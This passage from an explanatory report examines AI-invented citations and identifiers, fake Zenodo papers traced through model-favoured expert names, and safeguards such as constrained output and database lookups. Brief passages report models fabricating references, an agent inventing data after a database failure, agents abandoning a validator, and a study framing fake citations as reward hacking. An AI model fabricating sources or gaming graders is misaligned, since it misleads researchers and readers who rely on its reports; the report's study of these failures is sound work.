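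The researchers infer that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The claim that models put the phrase into recent papers is also an inference, since some authors may have got it from a faulty translation. The test started with text from papers that contained the error, which made it easier to reproduce, so a user who asks an ordinary question about microscopes may never see the phrase.

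In the other example, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake preprints about it in 2024. The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake, including thanks to a colleague at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*. Within weeks, chatbots including Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini described the condition as real. A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* later cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted the paper.

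That experiment shows that chatbots can repeat false medical information soon after it appears online, and that the information can then reach a published paper. The chatbots probably found it through web search, as ChatGPT did with the datafication article, rather than learning it in training, because a few weeks is very little time to train and release a new model.

Models may not memorise many invented references. Tay points out that each one makes up a tiny fraction of the training data, and in the 2026 test of 26 models, the references that the models invented rarely matched fabricated references in the literature. Models would be more likely to memorise an invented reference that hundreds of papers repeat than one that appears once.

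Tay suggests testing whether models produce known invented references more often than their frequency in the literature would predict. The models would need to run without web access, because otherwise a reference they looked up could be mistaken for one they remembered. Comparing models trained before and after a reference began to spread would also help distinguish remembered references from reinvented ones. The datafication article is so easy to reinvent that a less predictable title would make a better test.

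### Removing an entry

A citation-only entry comes from the papers that cite it, so removing it properly requires correcting those papers. Only their publishers can do that, and they first have to learn about the problem. Naddaf and Quill report that in January 2026 Cabanac posted a comment about the dental paper on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. The journal's correction in March replaced the false reference with one to Cabanac's real 2021 preprint. The neuroscientist Michał Wójcik has reported more than 500 papers on PubPeer containing DOIs that lead to the wrong work or do not resolve.

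The same process would be far slower for the datafication article. Its 43 citations could require dozens of separate requests, some to journals that never respond. Google Scholar would then have to revisit the corrected pages, and according to its help pages, updates to papers already in the index usually take six to nine months. Until then, readers can hide citation-only entries by unticking the "include citations" box beside the search results.

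A scholar can remove a false entry from their own profile, but it will stay in the search results. Google itself can remove material. RNZ's *Fake citations causing real-world damage* (2025) recounts how 12 fake papers by Larry Richardson, a cat, gained nearly 150 citations within hours. Google Scholar recognised the papers and citations as fake after a week. But this was a publicised stunt with all the papers under one name, so it was much easier to spot than one false title spread across the reference lists of unrelated papers.

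Complaining to the website that hosts a fake can also fail. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) describes how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Alan Said of a new paper under Said's name that Said had not written. After a complaint, the company that had registered the journal's web address replied that the article was gone, but the journal had only replaced Said's name with somebody else's. Two days later, the journal changed the name again.

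An invented work also stays in circulation after a paper that cites it is retracted. Publishers normally label the paper "retracted" but leave it online with its reference list, so indexes can still include its references and careless authors can still copy them. People sometimes keep citing the retracted paper itself, too. Science-Based Medicine mentions a 2005 paper that received about half of its 667 citations after its retraction in 2010.

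Topaz's team recommends screening published papers for fabricated references and adding a category for them to research integrity databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Google Scholar could compare its citation-only entries with the references listed there and attach warnings to any matches. This would be quicker than waiting for every citing journal to issue a correction, and it would avoid deleting entries for real works that are hard to find.

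People whose names appear on invented works are well placed to help identify them, but they often find out by chance. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a pharmaceutical journal article that criticised websites such as PubPeer as open to misuse and cited an article attributed to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, that he had never written.

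Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that on March 31, 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard and one of six scholars whom an article in the journal had falsely cited. The editor apologised and told her that the journal had retracted the article. An email like this takes a few minutes to write, and it gives the scholar the invented work's title to search for in case other papers have cited it.

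## Real DOIs for invented papers and authors on Zenodo

When a paper's authors are invented, there is no real scholar to complain that their name was misused. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes 1,655 papers on Zenodo, CERN's open repository, whose authors appear to be invented and whose journals do not seem to exist. All of the papers have working DOIs. The researchers found them by first identifying the names that language models give to made-up experts.

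### The names of invented experts

The project grew out of earlier work on recovering training text from language models. The name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in models trained on unrelated subjects because Claude Sonnet had written the training text and reused the name for its experts.

Brzozowski and Chung then wrote 30 requests for one fictional expert, such as a short biography of a marine biologist, and 30 for a pair, such as two co-authors. They sent the requests for one expert to nine versions of Claude, a range of GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They sent the requests for pairs to the same models, except some of the GPT models.

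When Gemini named a single expert, the name was Aris Thorne in 93% of replies. When it named two, 37% of the pairs were Thorne and Lena Petrova. The GPT models' most common name was Elara Voss, which appeared in up to 23% of replies and was not regularly paired with any other name. Claude's most common name was Elena Vasquez, often paired with Marcus Chen. The table gives the published percentages for Claude as replies out of 30.

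| Claude version, by release date | Vasquez as single expert | Vasquez in a pair request | Chen in a pair request | Both in a pair request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| Opus 4 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
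| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Brzozowski and Chung's figures support a weaker claim than their statement that the two names occur together far more often than chance would predict. If Sonnet 4 had chosen the names independently, about five of its replies would have contained both (18 × 9 / 30 = 5.4), and seven did. Across all nine versions, the same calculation gives about 13 replies, but there were 26.

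The pair became rarer in later versions, which Brzozowski and Chung attribute to the developer deliberately suppressing it. They offer no evidence from Anthropic, and a change in training data could have had the same effect. The decline is also uneven, since Opus 4.5 chose Vasquez as its single expert as often as Opus 4 did. A count of zero in only 30 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

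The wording of the request also affects which names a model produces. In another test that the paper cites, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer Marcus Chen 100 times out of 100. Newer models may just default to different names. Brzozowski and Chung note that the first name Priya tended to replace Elena in later Claude versions.

### The search of Zenodo

The journal titles *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering* had appeared beside these names. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for both titles and found 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers that their authors had archived, from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 had DOIs that Zenodo had issued.

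Neither title has an exact match in Crossref. Both have websites that publish PDFs and print DOIs that do not resolve. The sites also present real ISSNs, the codes that identify journals, as their own. One of these, 1001-9731, belongs to *Functional Materials*, an established Chinese journal. "Non-existent" therefore means that Brzozowski and Chung could find no publisher or ISSN that really belongs to either title. They regard the Zenodo records as an upgrade of the websites, with the same journal names but working DOIs.

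Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 of the 1,655 papers, just ahead of Liam Chen with 74. Brzozowski and Chung treat this as confirmation because they searched for journals, not for Vasquez. But they found the journals through papers by invented authors, so the two searches were not independent.

A search for Vasquez alone would have found fewer than 5% of the records. None of the other leading authors' names was among those the models produced most often in the tests. Eight Italian-sounding names appear on exactly 17 papers each. A program may have rotated through a list of names, or the eight "co-authors" may share the same 17 papers.

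The case against most of the records therefore rests on what they have in common, not on the names. Brzozowski and Chung do not report checking each author, and some could be real people, such as customers who paid a paper mill to be listed alongside invented colleagues.

### How a DOI is registered

Anyone with a free account can obtain a DOI on Zenodo, as 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* points out. The process has three steps:

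1. The uploader adds a file and fills in a form with the title, authors and publication date, and a journal if there is one.
2. Zenodo creates a DOI that begins with 10.5281/zenodo and sends it to the registration agency DataCite, along with the details from the form.
3. DataCite stores the details and registers the DOI with the global handle server, the system that directs readers from a DOI to the right web page.

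If a work already has a DOI, the uploader can enter that one instead, according to Harvard Medical School. The six genuine papers kept their existing DOIs this way.

The resulting record combines the uploader's entries with data the computers recorded. DataCite's *What is the difference between the "created", "registered" and "published" date* explains the three dates in the table.

| Detail in the record | Where it comes from |
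|---|---|
| Title, authors, journal, volume and issue | The uploader |
| "Published" date | The uploader |
| "Created" date | DataCite's system, when it creates the DOI's record |
| "Registered" date | DataCite's system, when the DOI enters the global handle server |

The last two dates are usually the same, but they differ if a DOI starts as a draft.

A DOI from Zenodo shows when Zenodo registered it for a particular page, but not whether the listed authors exist or the named journal published the paper.

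### What the dates show

The 1,655 records have publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite registered 99% of their DOIs in March and April 2026. Zenodo had received one or two such records a month until the end of 2025. The number rose to 991 in March and 666 in April, or about 32 and 22 a day. This strongly suggests that a program was uploading them.

The gap between the dates does not by itself prove deliberate backdating, although Brzozowski and Chung call it proof. If a researcher published a genuine article in June 2021 and archived it on Zenodo in March 2026, the correct publication date would be June 2021, and the record would show the same gap of almost five years.

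The gap becomes suspicious when no real journal could have published the paper in 2021, and more so when hundreds of similar papers appear together. If a web archive has old copies of the two journals' websites, they could show more directly whether the papers were online in their stated publication years.

Most of the claimed period falls before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A reader who sees the date 2021 is less likely to suspect a chatbot, but nobody has shown that this was the reason for choosing it.

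### Why the usual checks pass

A citation of one of these records, unlike a fabricated reference, would pass both an existence check and a comparison of titles and authors. It would also satisfy the strict rule that rejects citation-only entries and, if the validator had the paper's text, pass DisMech's quotation check.

The intent also looks different. The dental paper that falsely cited Guillaume Cabanac seems to contain an unchecked suggestion from a chatbot, but nobody uploads hundreds of papers from a false journal by accident. The choice of names does look careless, though. Whoever ran the operation apparently kept the names that a model produced, and one of them helped expose it.

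Brzozowski and Chung do not identify the uploader or a motive. The uploader may have wanted to inflate citation counts, since the papers cite real work and an index that included them would raise the cited authors' counts. Counting which works the 1,655 papers cite most often would be a simple test of this.

However, a high count would not prove who was responsible. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a similar case on preprint servers. One researcher denied having any role in the articles or benefiting from their citations, and had asked the servers to remove them. SSRN had taken down 11 of 15 articles.

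### Would the three markers work elsewhere?

Brzozowski and Chung list three markers that all the Zenodo records share. Each marker also occurs in genuine records, and a more careful forger could avoid it.

| Marker | Genuine records that could have it | How a forger could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The journal does not exist | Papers from small journals that Crossref does not cover | Name a real journal |
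| The publication date is years before the DOI's registration | Any older paper that its author archives late | Enter the current date |
| The record has no link to a publisher's DOI | Papers from journals that do not issue DOIs, or whose authors left the field empty | Link to any real DOI |

The missing journal is the most useful marker. A forger who names a real journal instead risks being caught another way, because anyone can check that journal's table of contents for the paper.

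A missing link to the publisher's version is the weakest sign of a false record. Brzozowski and Chung say that genuine self-archived papers invariably include this link, but their search included only six genuine papers. They also found that the prefix 10.5281/zenodo perfectly separated false records from genuine ones, but this works only within their search because Zenodo gives the same prefix to genuine datasets, software and reports.

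A sudden burst of papers from one obscure journal may be a better warning sign for other repositories. A program can count uploads by journal title without evaluating any paper, and a person can then check the outliers. Genuine journals sometimes upload their back issues in bulk, so a high count alone doesn't prove fabrication.

The search covered two journal titles, so the number of similar records under other titles is unknown.

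### How far the papers had spread

By May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that the contamination had not yet spread, but they give no results for these records in OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Any index that collects DataCite's records could have copied them.

Semantic Scholar's checks may not explain their absence, because the site did list two papers by Elara Voss. One had a working DOI from a conference in North Macedonia, and the other gave a false affiliation with the Max Planck institutes in Germany.

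The invented names were more common on ResearchGate, a website where researchers post their papers. Brzozowski and Chung collected 436 publication pages there. One profile, which ResearchGate had verified through a university email address, listed 35 papers on subjects as unrelated as software security, oil refining and medical imaging. None had any citations. One of the papers listed both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as authors, although the two names are typical of different companies' models.

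To see whether such papers were increasing, the researchers searched ResearchGate for pairs of the invented experts' surnames, such as Vasquez and Thorne. As a control, they searched for pairs of similar surnames that models do not favour, such as Ramirez and Fletcher. The control pairs appeared on 2 to 11 new pages a month. The number of new pages with the invented experts' surnames rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026.

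The comparison exaggerates the difference because the standard search for the invented names collected up to three pages of results per query, while the control search collected only one. The increase over time is better evidence, although only 55% of the publication pages had a usable date.

Brzozowski and Chung also suggest that ResearchGate's dates, which they treat as upload dates, can help show when a model was in use. But two of their examples that list Elena Vasquez as an author are dated October 2024, seven months before Claude Sonnet 4 came out. Either earlier models already favoured the name, which the researchers did not test, or the dates are unreliable.

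### Real people with the same names

Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are ordinary names, and Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that real people have them. In the cases they describe in detail, they looked for a person with the given name who worked in the stated field at the stated institution. That search is still necessary when a name is on a list of those that models often generate.

The names can also end up on a web page by accident. Some website templates include placeholder customer reviews by "Elena Vasquez", and anyone who forgets to replace them publishes the name. Other uses are plainly deceptive. 404 Media reports that a company selling AI-generated medical research as human work presented an Elena Vasquez as its founder until the outlet exposed it.

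The false records could harm any real researcher named Elena Vasquez. An index that groups papers by author name might add some of the 77 papers to that person's profile, and an editor who had heard about the invented Vasquez might distrust a genuine submission.

The names may also become less useful as evidence. Michał Brzozowski told 404 Media that pages containing them are now entering the training data of all models, so a name may soon no longer indicate a particular model.

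### Zenodo's rules and screening

Zenodo screens uploads. *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* describes an automatic classifier that approves users, blocks them or refers them for moderation. Human moderators also review content, but they are not experts in every field and cannot judge its scientific quality. Until Zenodo approves a user, it limits the visibility of their uploads in search results.

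These measures suit advertisements better than false papers, which have titles, abstracts and references like real ones. Hiding a record from search engines also does not cancel its DOI. The 991 uploads in March may not have stood out either. CERN's *Zenodo*, an older account of the service, reports an intake of almost 10,000 records a week. At that rate, the uploads would have been about 2% of the month's total.

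An earlier version of *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* already banned fake journals and the bulk upload of journals without permission. The newer version also bans AI-generated content with no verifiable basis in human research. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* makes uploaders and listed authors responsible for any fabricated references, but this has little effect when the listed authors do not exist.

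Zenodo encourages users to register with an institutional email address, and *What can I do to avoid spam detection?* explains that such users send very little spam. An institutional address is a sensible signal for a classifier, but the ResearchGate profile with 35 unrelated papers also had a verified university address.

Checking the claimed journal would address this case more directly. Zenodo already does something similar for its collection of EU-funded research. According to *AI Usage Notice v1.0*, a model compares each record's title and description with the grant it names. Looking up a journal's title and ISSN would not need a model. Some real journals would fail the lookup, so records that fail should go to a moderator instead of being blocked.

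The Zenodo team knew about the general problem before these uploads. *The dark corners of open science*, a September 2025 talk by Ioannidis, Mackenzie and colleagues, warned that AI-generated content and predatory journals were polluting the network of scholarly records. But by early December 2026, Zenodo, CERN and DataCite had apparently not responded publicly to Brzozowski and Chung's findings. Nobody appears to have published a count of the records still online.

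### What remains after a removal

Deleting the records would leave their DOIs in place. Zenodo replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" page so that links to it keep working, as OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) explains. Uploaders can delete a record themselves for 30 days, and after that they have to give Zenodo a reason.

At DataCite, the DOI of a removed record changes from "findable" to "registered". The DOI no longer appears in public search results, but DataCite's *DOI States* notes that registered DOIs are still in the global handle system. A program that tests only whether a DOI resolves would therefore pass a paper that Zenodo had deleted as fake. To detect the deletion, the program would have to read the page and recognise it as a tombstone.

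An index that copied the record before its removal may keep it. DataCite's *How can I detect removed records, including retractions, with the REST API?* recommends that indexes look for DOIs whose state has changed, but this requires a DataCite member's login. Users without one can see only that the record no longer appears in the public data. Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge (2026) write in *Zenodo performance* that Zenodo is also developing bulk downloads of its records to reduce the load on its servers. Anyone who uses such a copy would need to compare it regularly with a newer one and investigate any DOI missing from the newer copy.

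## Preventing invented identifiers before they are written

Tracking down every copy of an invented identifier is slow, and some copies will survive. It usually takes less work to stop a model from writing one. Developers can reward a model for marking an identifier as unknown rather than inventing it, give the model a database to search, or have ordinary software fill in the identifier.

### Why models guess

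Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess rather than say they don't know because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing the HPO code for ataxia correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 100 points and writes about 900 wrong codes. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests will therefore end up with models that guess.

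Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in each question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right, *p*, is above a threshold *t*, a correct answer should earn one point and a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

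| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" always scores 0, so a model that is 60% sure should answer at the 50% threshold and decline at the other two. (The paper gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

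The rule works only if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. After its initial training, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models are especially prone to guessing codes. They calculate that when facts follow no pattern, a model fresh from its initial training will have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appeared only once in the training text. HPO codes, which appear about once each on average in PubMed Central, are close to the worst case. These errors are avoidable in principle, because a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none.

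*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that training models on people's preferences can reward fabricated citations as much as real ones, because the two look equally good to anyone who does not check them. The study tests for this by comparing versions of the same model from successive training stages. It includes questions that have no correct citation, so any citation a model offers must be fabricated. If fabrication rises after preference training, developers will need to check citations when they grade answers, because improving a model's memory would not remove the incentive to fabricate them.

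### How often current models decline

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* reports how often models without search declined to provide references. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, both explaining that they could not supply reliable details. Every other model declined less than 3%.

Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all its responses, but in 21.3% of those where it gave an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered, had a fabrication rate of 13.0%. If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly the prompts it was likely to get wrong, its remaining answers should have been more reliable.

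A newer model may also decline to answer less often than the one it replaces. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it can't use search. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found a change in the same direction in open models answering mathematics questions without internet access. DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5, all from 2026, cited far more works than their 2025 predecessors and produced more fake citations per response. The paper suggests that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find. Without the tools, the models may keep citing and invent the sources. This conjecture would explain why an agent whose database connection fails might make up the missing information, as one did at the Gene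 Ontology workshop.

Web search reduces fabricated identifiers but does not eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with real web search results still fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

### Looking codes up

A model does not have to generate an identifier from memory if the correct one is in its input. Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, tested this on experiments from Gemma, a curated database of gene activity data unrelated to Google's Gemma models. They gave GPT-4o each experiment's description, along with the paper if it was freely available, and asked it to identify the mouse strains or cell lines used.

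The list of 156 strains fit in the prompt, but the list of 46,032 cell lines was too long. GPT-4o therefore first wrote the cell line names it found as plain text. A search program then retrieved the 50 ontology terms closest in meaning to each name, and GPT-4o chose one of them.

GPT-4o correctly annotated 77% of 6,013 mouse strain experiments and 59% of 3,377 cell line experiments. The strain figure slightly overstates how often the identifiers were right, because the reviewers accepted a correctly named strain even with the wrong identifier. An automatic comparison found exact matches for 70%.

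Most of the remaining errors were missing terms or real terms that did not belong. For example, GPT-4o returned the substrain FVB/NJ for one experiment when the text mentioned only FVB. Adding a prompt instruction to use the more general strain significantly reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. In another experiment, the search program ranked the correct term for "BJ cells" 87th, so it was never passed to GPT-4o, which returned "BJ-derived cell line" instead. A validator like DisMech's would pass both wrong answers if each code matched its label.

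The newer models Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no statistically significant improvement over GPT-4o on samples of 500 experiments. Plain text matching would not be enough either, because a paper may mention strains that its authors did not use. The matching program text2term proposed the strain C57BL for 297 of 500 experiments and was wrong in all but one.

The most useful safeguard was a quotation with each answer. All four models that Rogic and colleagues checked quoted the source accurately more than 98% of the time, not counting differences in punctuation and spacing. The quotation for the FVB/NJ error contained only "FVB", so a curator could see the mistake at once. GPT-4o's answers also exposed errors by human curators in 247 experiments.

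### Agents and human curators

In *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, Balhoff and Lapp (2026) gave agents the harder task of turning descriptions of vertebrate anatomy, such as the shape of a tooth, into combinations of ontology terms. Each agent could read the original paper, search four ontologies and run a validator that checked codes and labels as DisMech's does.

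The researchers compared five agents with three trained curators from a 2018 study. On nearly every measure, the agents fell within the curators' range. Three Claude agents beat two of the curators on most measures, but the most experienced curator did best overall. With only three curators, the range is wide, so falling within it is a modest achievement.

The scores also give credit for near misses. One measure divides the number of broader categories that two annotations share by the number that apply to either. If one annotation has 8 broader categories, the other has 10, and they share 6, the score is 6 / (8 + 10 − 6) = 0.5. An agent can therefore score well without choosing the exact term, and Balhoff and Lapp do not report how many terms were wrong. The correct answers have also been public since 2018, so the models may have trained on them.

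Cost is the strongest argument for the agents. The two Claude Opus models cost about $0.26 and $0.43 per anatomical feature. Balhoff and Lapp estimate that a human curator would cost $7.41 to $54.35 per feature, assuming $100 an hour.

Lookup tools help only if the model uses them properly. Neither of two open models running on a laptop completed the task. They fabricated identifiers, stopped using the validator, or quit early.

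Adding search results to a prompt can make answers worse. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an assistant that a research group can run on its own computers to search its own papers. In tests, the model Qwen3.8 answered 38.7% of 199 biology questions correctly from memory, but only 21.1% when a program put the five closest search results in the prompt. Those results often lacked the answer, and the model declined to answer about half the questions. When it could choose what to search for and read whole papers, it answered 87.4% correctly.

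### Checking claims against databases

A model can also write first and check afterwards. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built a system of this kind at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The user supplies a group of genes, and GeneAgent describes the biological process they share. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-4 proposes a name for the process and writes an explanation.
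2. A checking agent splits this text into separate claims, uses the gene symbols in each claim to query databases, and labels the claim supported, partially supported or refuted.
3. GPT-4 revises the claims that failed.
4. GPT-4 combines the results into a final answer.

The agent can reach 18 databases through four web services. In tests, Wang and colleagues stopped it from checking gene sets against the database they came from, since it could otherwise have looked up the answer.

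In a test on 1,106 gene sets, GeneAgent checked 15,903 claims. It found 84% supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted, and reached no clear decision on the other 7%. The gain over GPT-4 alone was modest. On the largest dataset, the average similarity between the proposed and correct names rose from 0.689 to 0.705. GeneAgent produced 15 names that scored a perfect match, compared with three for GPT-4.

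News reports on GeneAgent often cite a figure of 92%. According to NIH (2025), this is the share of the checking agent's decisions that two experts judged correct in a sample of 132 claims from ten gene sets. It doesn't measure what share of GeneAgent's final statements are true or what share of false claims the agent catches. If about 84% of the sampled claims were true, a checker that approved every claim would have been right about 84% of the time. To judge how well the agent catches errors, readers would need to know how many of the false claims it labelled as refuted.

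Unlike a comparison of codes and labels, GeneAgent can check statements about what genes do. But it uses a language model to interpret the database entries, so it can make mistakes too. It also does not check references, and it could not verify claims that contained no gene name.

### Choosing from a closed list

A program can prevent invented codes altogether by using constrained output, which blocks every token that could not continue a permitted answer. Suppose the only permitted codes are HP:0001250 (seizure), HP:0001251 (ataxia) and HP:0001257 (spasticity). Once the model has written "HP:000125", the program allows only 0, 1 or 7.

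Constrained output is stricter than putting the list in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 still hallucinated 6.0% of its answers in the *MetaHarmonizer* test when the prompt included all the labels. Even constrained output, however, does not stop the model from wrongly choosing 0 when the patient has ataxia. Having the model choose between the words "seizure", "ataxia" and "spasticity" and letting the program add the code is safer, because models remember names much better than numbers.

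The list also needs an option for "none of these". In *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, Hamed and Rocha (2026) had ChatGPT generate 10,000 symptoms and retrieved the 30 closest ontology terms for each. Seven models then voted on the best match without such an option, and every symptom received a term, although for 23% of them only two or three models agreed.

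Hamed and Rocha's method left no symptom unmatched, but this does not establish their conclusion that it reduced hallucination to zero. If the ontology had no term for a symptom, the method could still assign the nearest one, replacing an obvious gap with a mismatched identifier. The votes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all seven models chose from the same 30 terms. It would be sensible to send the 23% on which the models disagreed to a curator.

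### Letting software write the code

The safest arrangement is for the model never to write an identifier. *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* (Caufield, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that splits the work between a model and a matching program. For a recipe, the model reads "garlic powder (2 tablespoons)" and fills in two fields, the food and the amount. The program then searches food ontologies for "garlic powder" and returns FOODON:03301844. It can reject an identifier whose prefix is not on an approved list. An item with no ontology term gets a placeholder such as `_:ChoppedOnion`, which does not look like a real identifier.

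Caufield and colleagues tested SPIRES on 100 Gene Ontology terms. It found 98 correct codes with GPT-3.5-turbo and 97 with GPT-4-turbo. When the researchers asked the models directly, without SPIRES, GPT-3.5-turbo supplied 100 codes, of which three were correct, and GPT-4-turbo refused to supply any.

The model can still cause errors by changing the words it passes to the matching program. On 100 disease names, SPIRES found 97 correct codes with GPT-3.5-turbo but only 18 with GPT-4-turbo. One cause may have been that the model shortened names, such as "skin damage" for "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to". In another test, a model was given a title about a class of blood pressure drugs and wrote down lisinopril, one drug in that class. The matching program can find the correct code for lisinopril, but the title does not mention that drug.

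The same division of work suits references, because a model that names the right paper often gets its details wrong. In the test of 26 models, among references that named a real paper and had a working identifier, 97.1% had the correct journal but only 51.7% had the correct author list. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author followed by invented names.

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that copies whole records from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. A language model searches DBLP, picks a paper and passes its database key to the tool. The tool downloads the reference and saves it to a file without showing it to the model. If the key is invalid, the tool returns an error. Szeider tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague citations, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", running the test three times and averaging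 the results.

| Result | Web search only (%) | DBLP search, model writes the reference (%) | DBLP search, software writes the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in every main field | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Not found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| False details | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With web search alone, the model changed the unfamiliar name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad and made up page numbers. Copying the record ended such errors but did not change how often the model picked the wrong paper. Szeider points out that users could resolve many vague citations if the tool asked them which paper they meant.

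### Reference tags

Munin's designers noticed that a tool that accepts only DOIs can lead a model to invent one when it has only a paper's title. Munin therefore also accepts titles, web addresses and other identifiers, each tagged with its type, and ordinary software then finds the record. If a DOI appears in neither the user's request nor an earlier search result, Munin can flag it as possibly invented.

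According to Fischer and colleagues, the most dangerous mistake is a DOI that leads to the wrong paper. The assistant may read that paper carefully and quote it accurately, so every later check passes. A person would notice a wrong title much sooner than a wrong DOI.

Munin can also withhold data from the main model. When Munin extracts a table from a paper, the main model receives only a label for the table and five sample rows, so the model cannot retype the rest incorrectly.

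Fischer and colleagues asked three models about 100 papers that do not exist and found no fabricated local citations in the 300 responses. They counted only DOIs that matched papers in the group's own collection, so the models may still have cited irrelevant papers. Qwen3.8 also cited a real paper in 13 of its 100 refusals, and the researchers read only four of these to see whether it was offering the paper as the answer.

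In a second, more informative test, the researchers took questions that each model had answered correctly, removed the paper containing the answer and asked again. The models declined 80% to 89% of the time and gave a wrong answer to four of the 79 questions. An earlier version of Munin had no explicit result for a missing paper, and adding one helped raise the share of correct refusals from 20% to 67%.

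This reliability makes Munin slower than a model answering from memory, by a factor of four to 20 depending on the model and the hardware. In about 9% of the answers Munin gave, its reading agent also misinterpreted a real sentence that it had quoted.

### From request to stored record

This example combines a closed list with separate matching. A doctor asks for HPO codes for this note: "The boy has a tremor, is unusually floppy and shows a positive lantern sign." The lantern sign is fictional, so the HPO has no term for it.

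The model first copies the three findings as plain text. A program searches the HPO for each one. "Tremor" is an official label, so the program adds its code immediately. "Unusually floppy" has no exact match, so the program offers the model a short list: hypotonia, muscle weakness or none of these. The model chooses hypotonia, and the program adds the code. For the lantern sign, the program finds only unrelated terms, and the model chooses "none of these". The stored record looks like this:

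```yaml
findings:
  - source_text: "a tremor"
    status: exact_match
    id: HP:0001337
    label: Tremor
  - source_text: "unusually floppy"
    status: chosen_from_list
    id: HP:0001252
    label: Hypotonia
  - source_text: "a positive lantern sign"
    status: no_match
    id: null
    label: null
```

A `null` value means that the code is unknown. Munin likewise uses an explicit null for missing author names, because a model may treat an absent field as "not applicable". The program should also prevent the model from filling in the null field later.

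The status tells people and programs what to do next:

| Status | Code stored? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `exact_match` | Yes | Routine checks |
| `chosen_from_list` | Yes | A curator compares the label with the original words |
| `no_match` | No | A curator looks for a term or asks the HPO to add one |
| `lookup_failed` | No | The program tries again when the database is available |

Keeping the last two apart matters, because a broken connection says nothing about whether a term exists.

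The standard merge functions in pandas and R treat two missing keys as equal, so they could link the lantern sign to every row in another table that also lacks a code. The analyst should set aside rows without a code before merging.

An error would still get through if the note said "no tremor" and the model copied only "tremor". The record would then have the right code and label for a symptom the boy does not have. Storing the whole sentence from the note would make that mistake easier for a curator to find.

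### Comparing the measures

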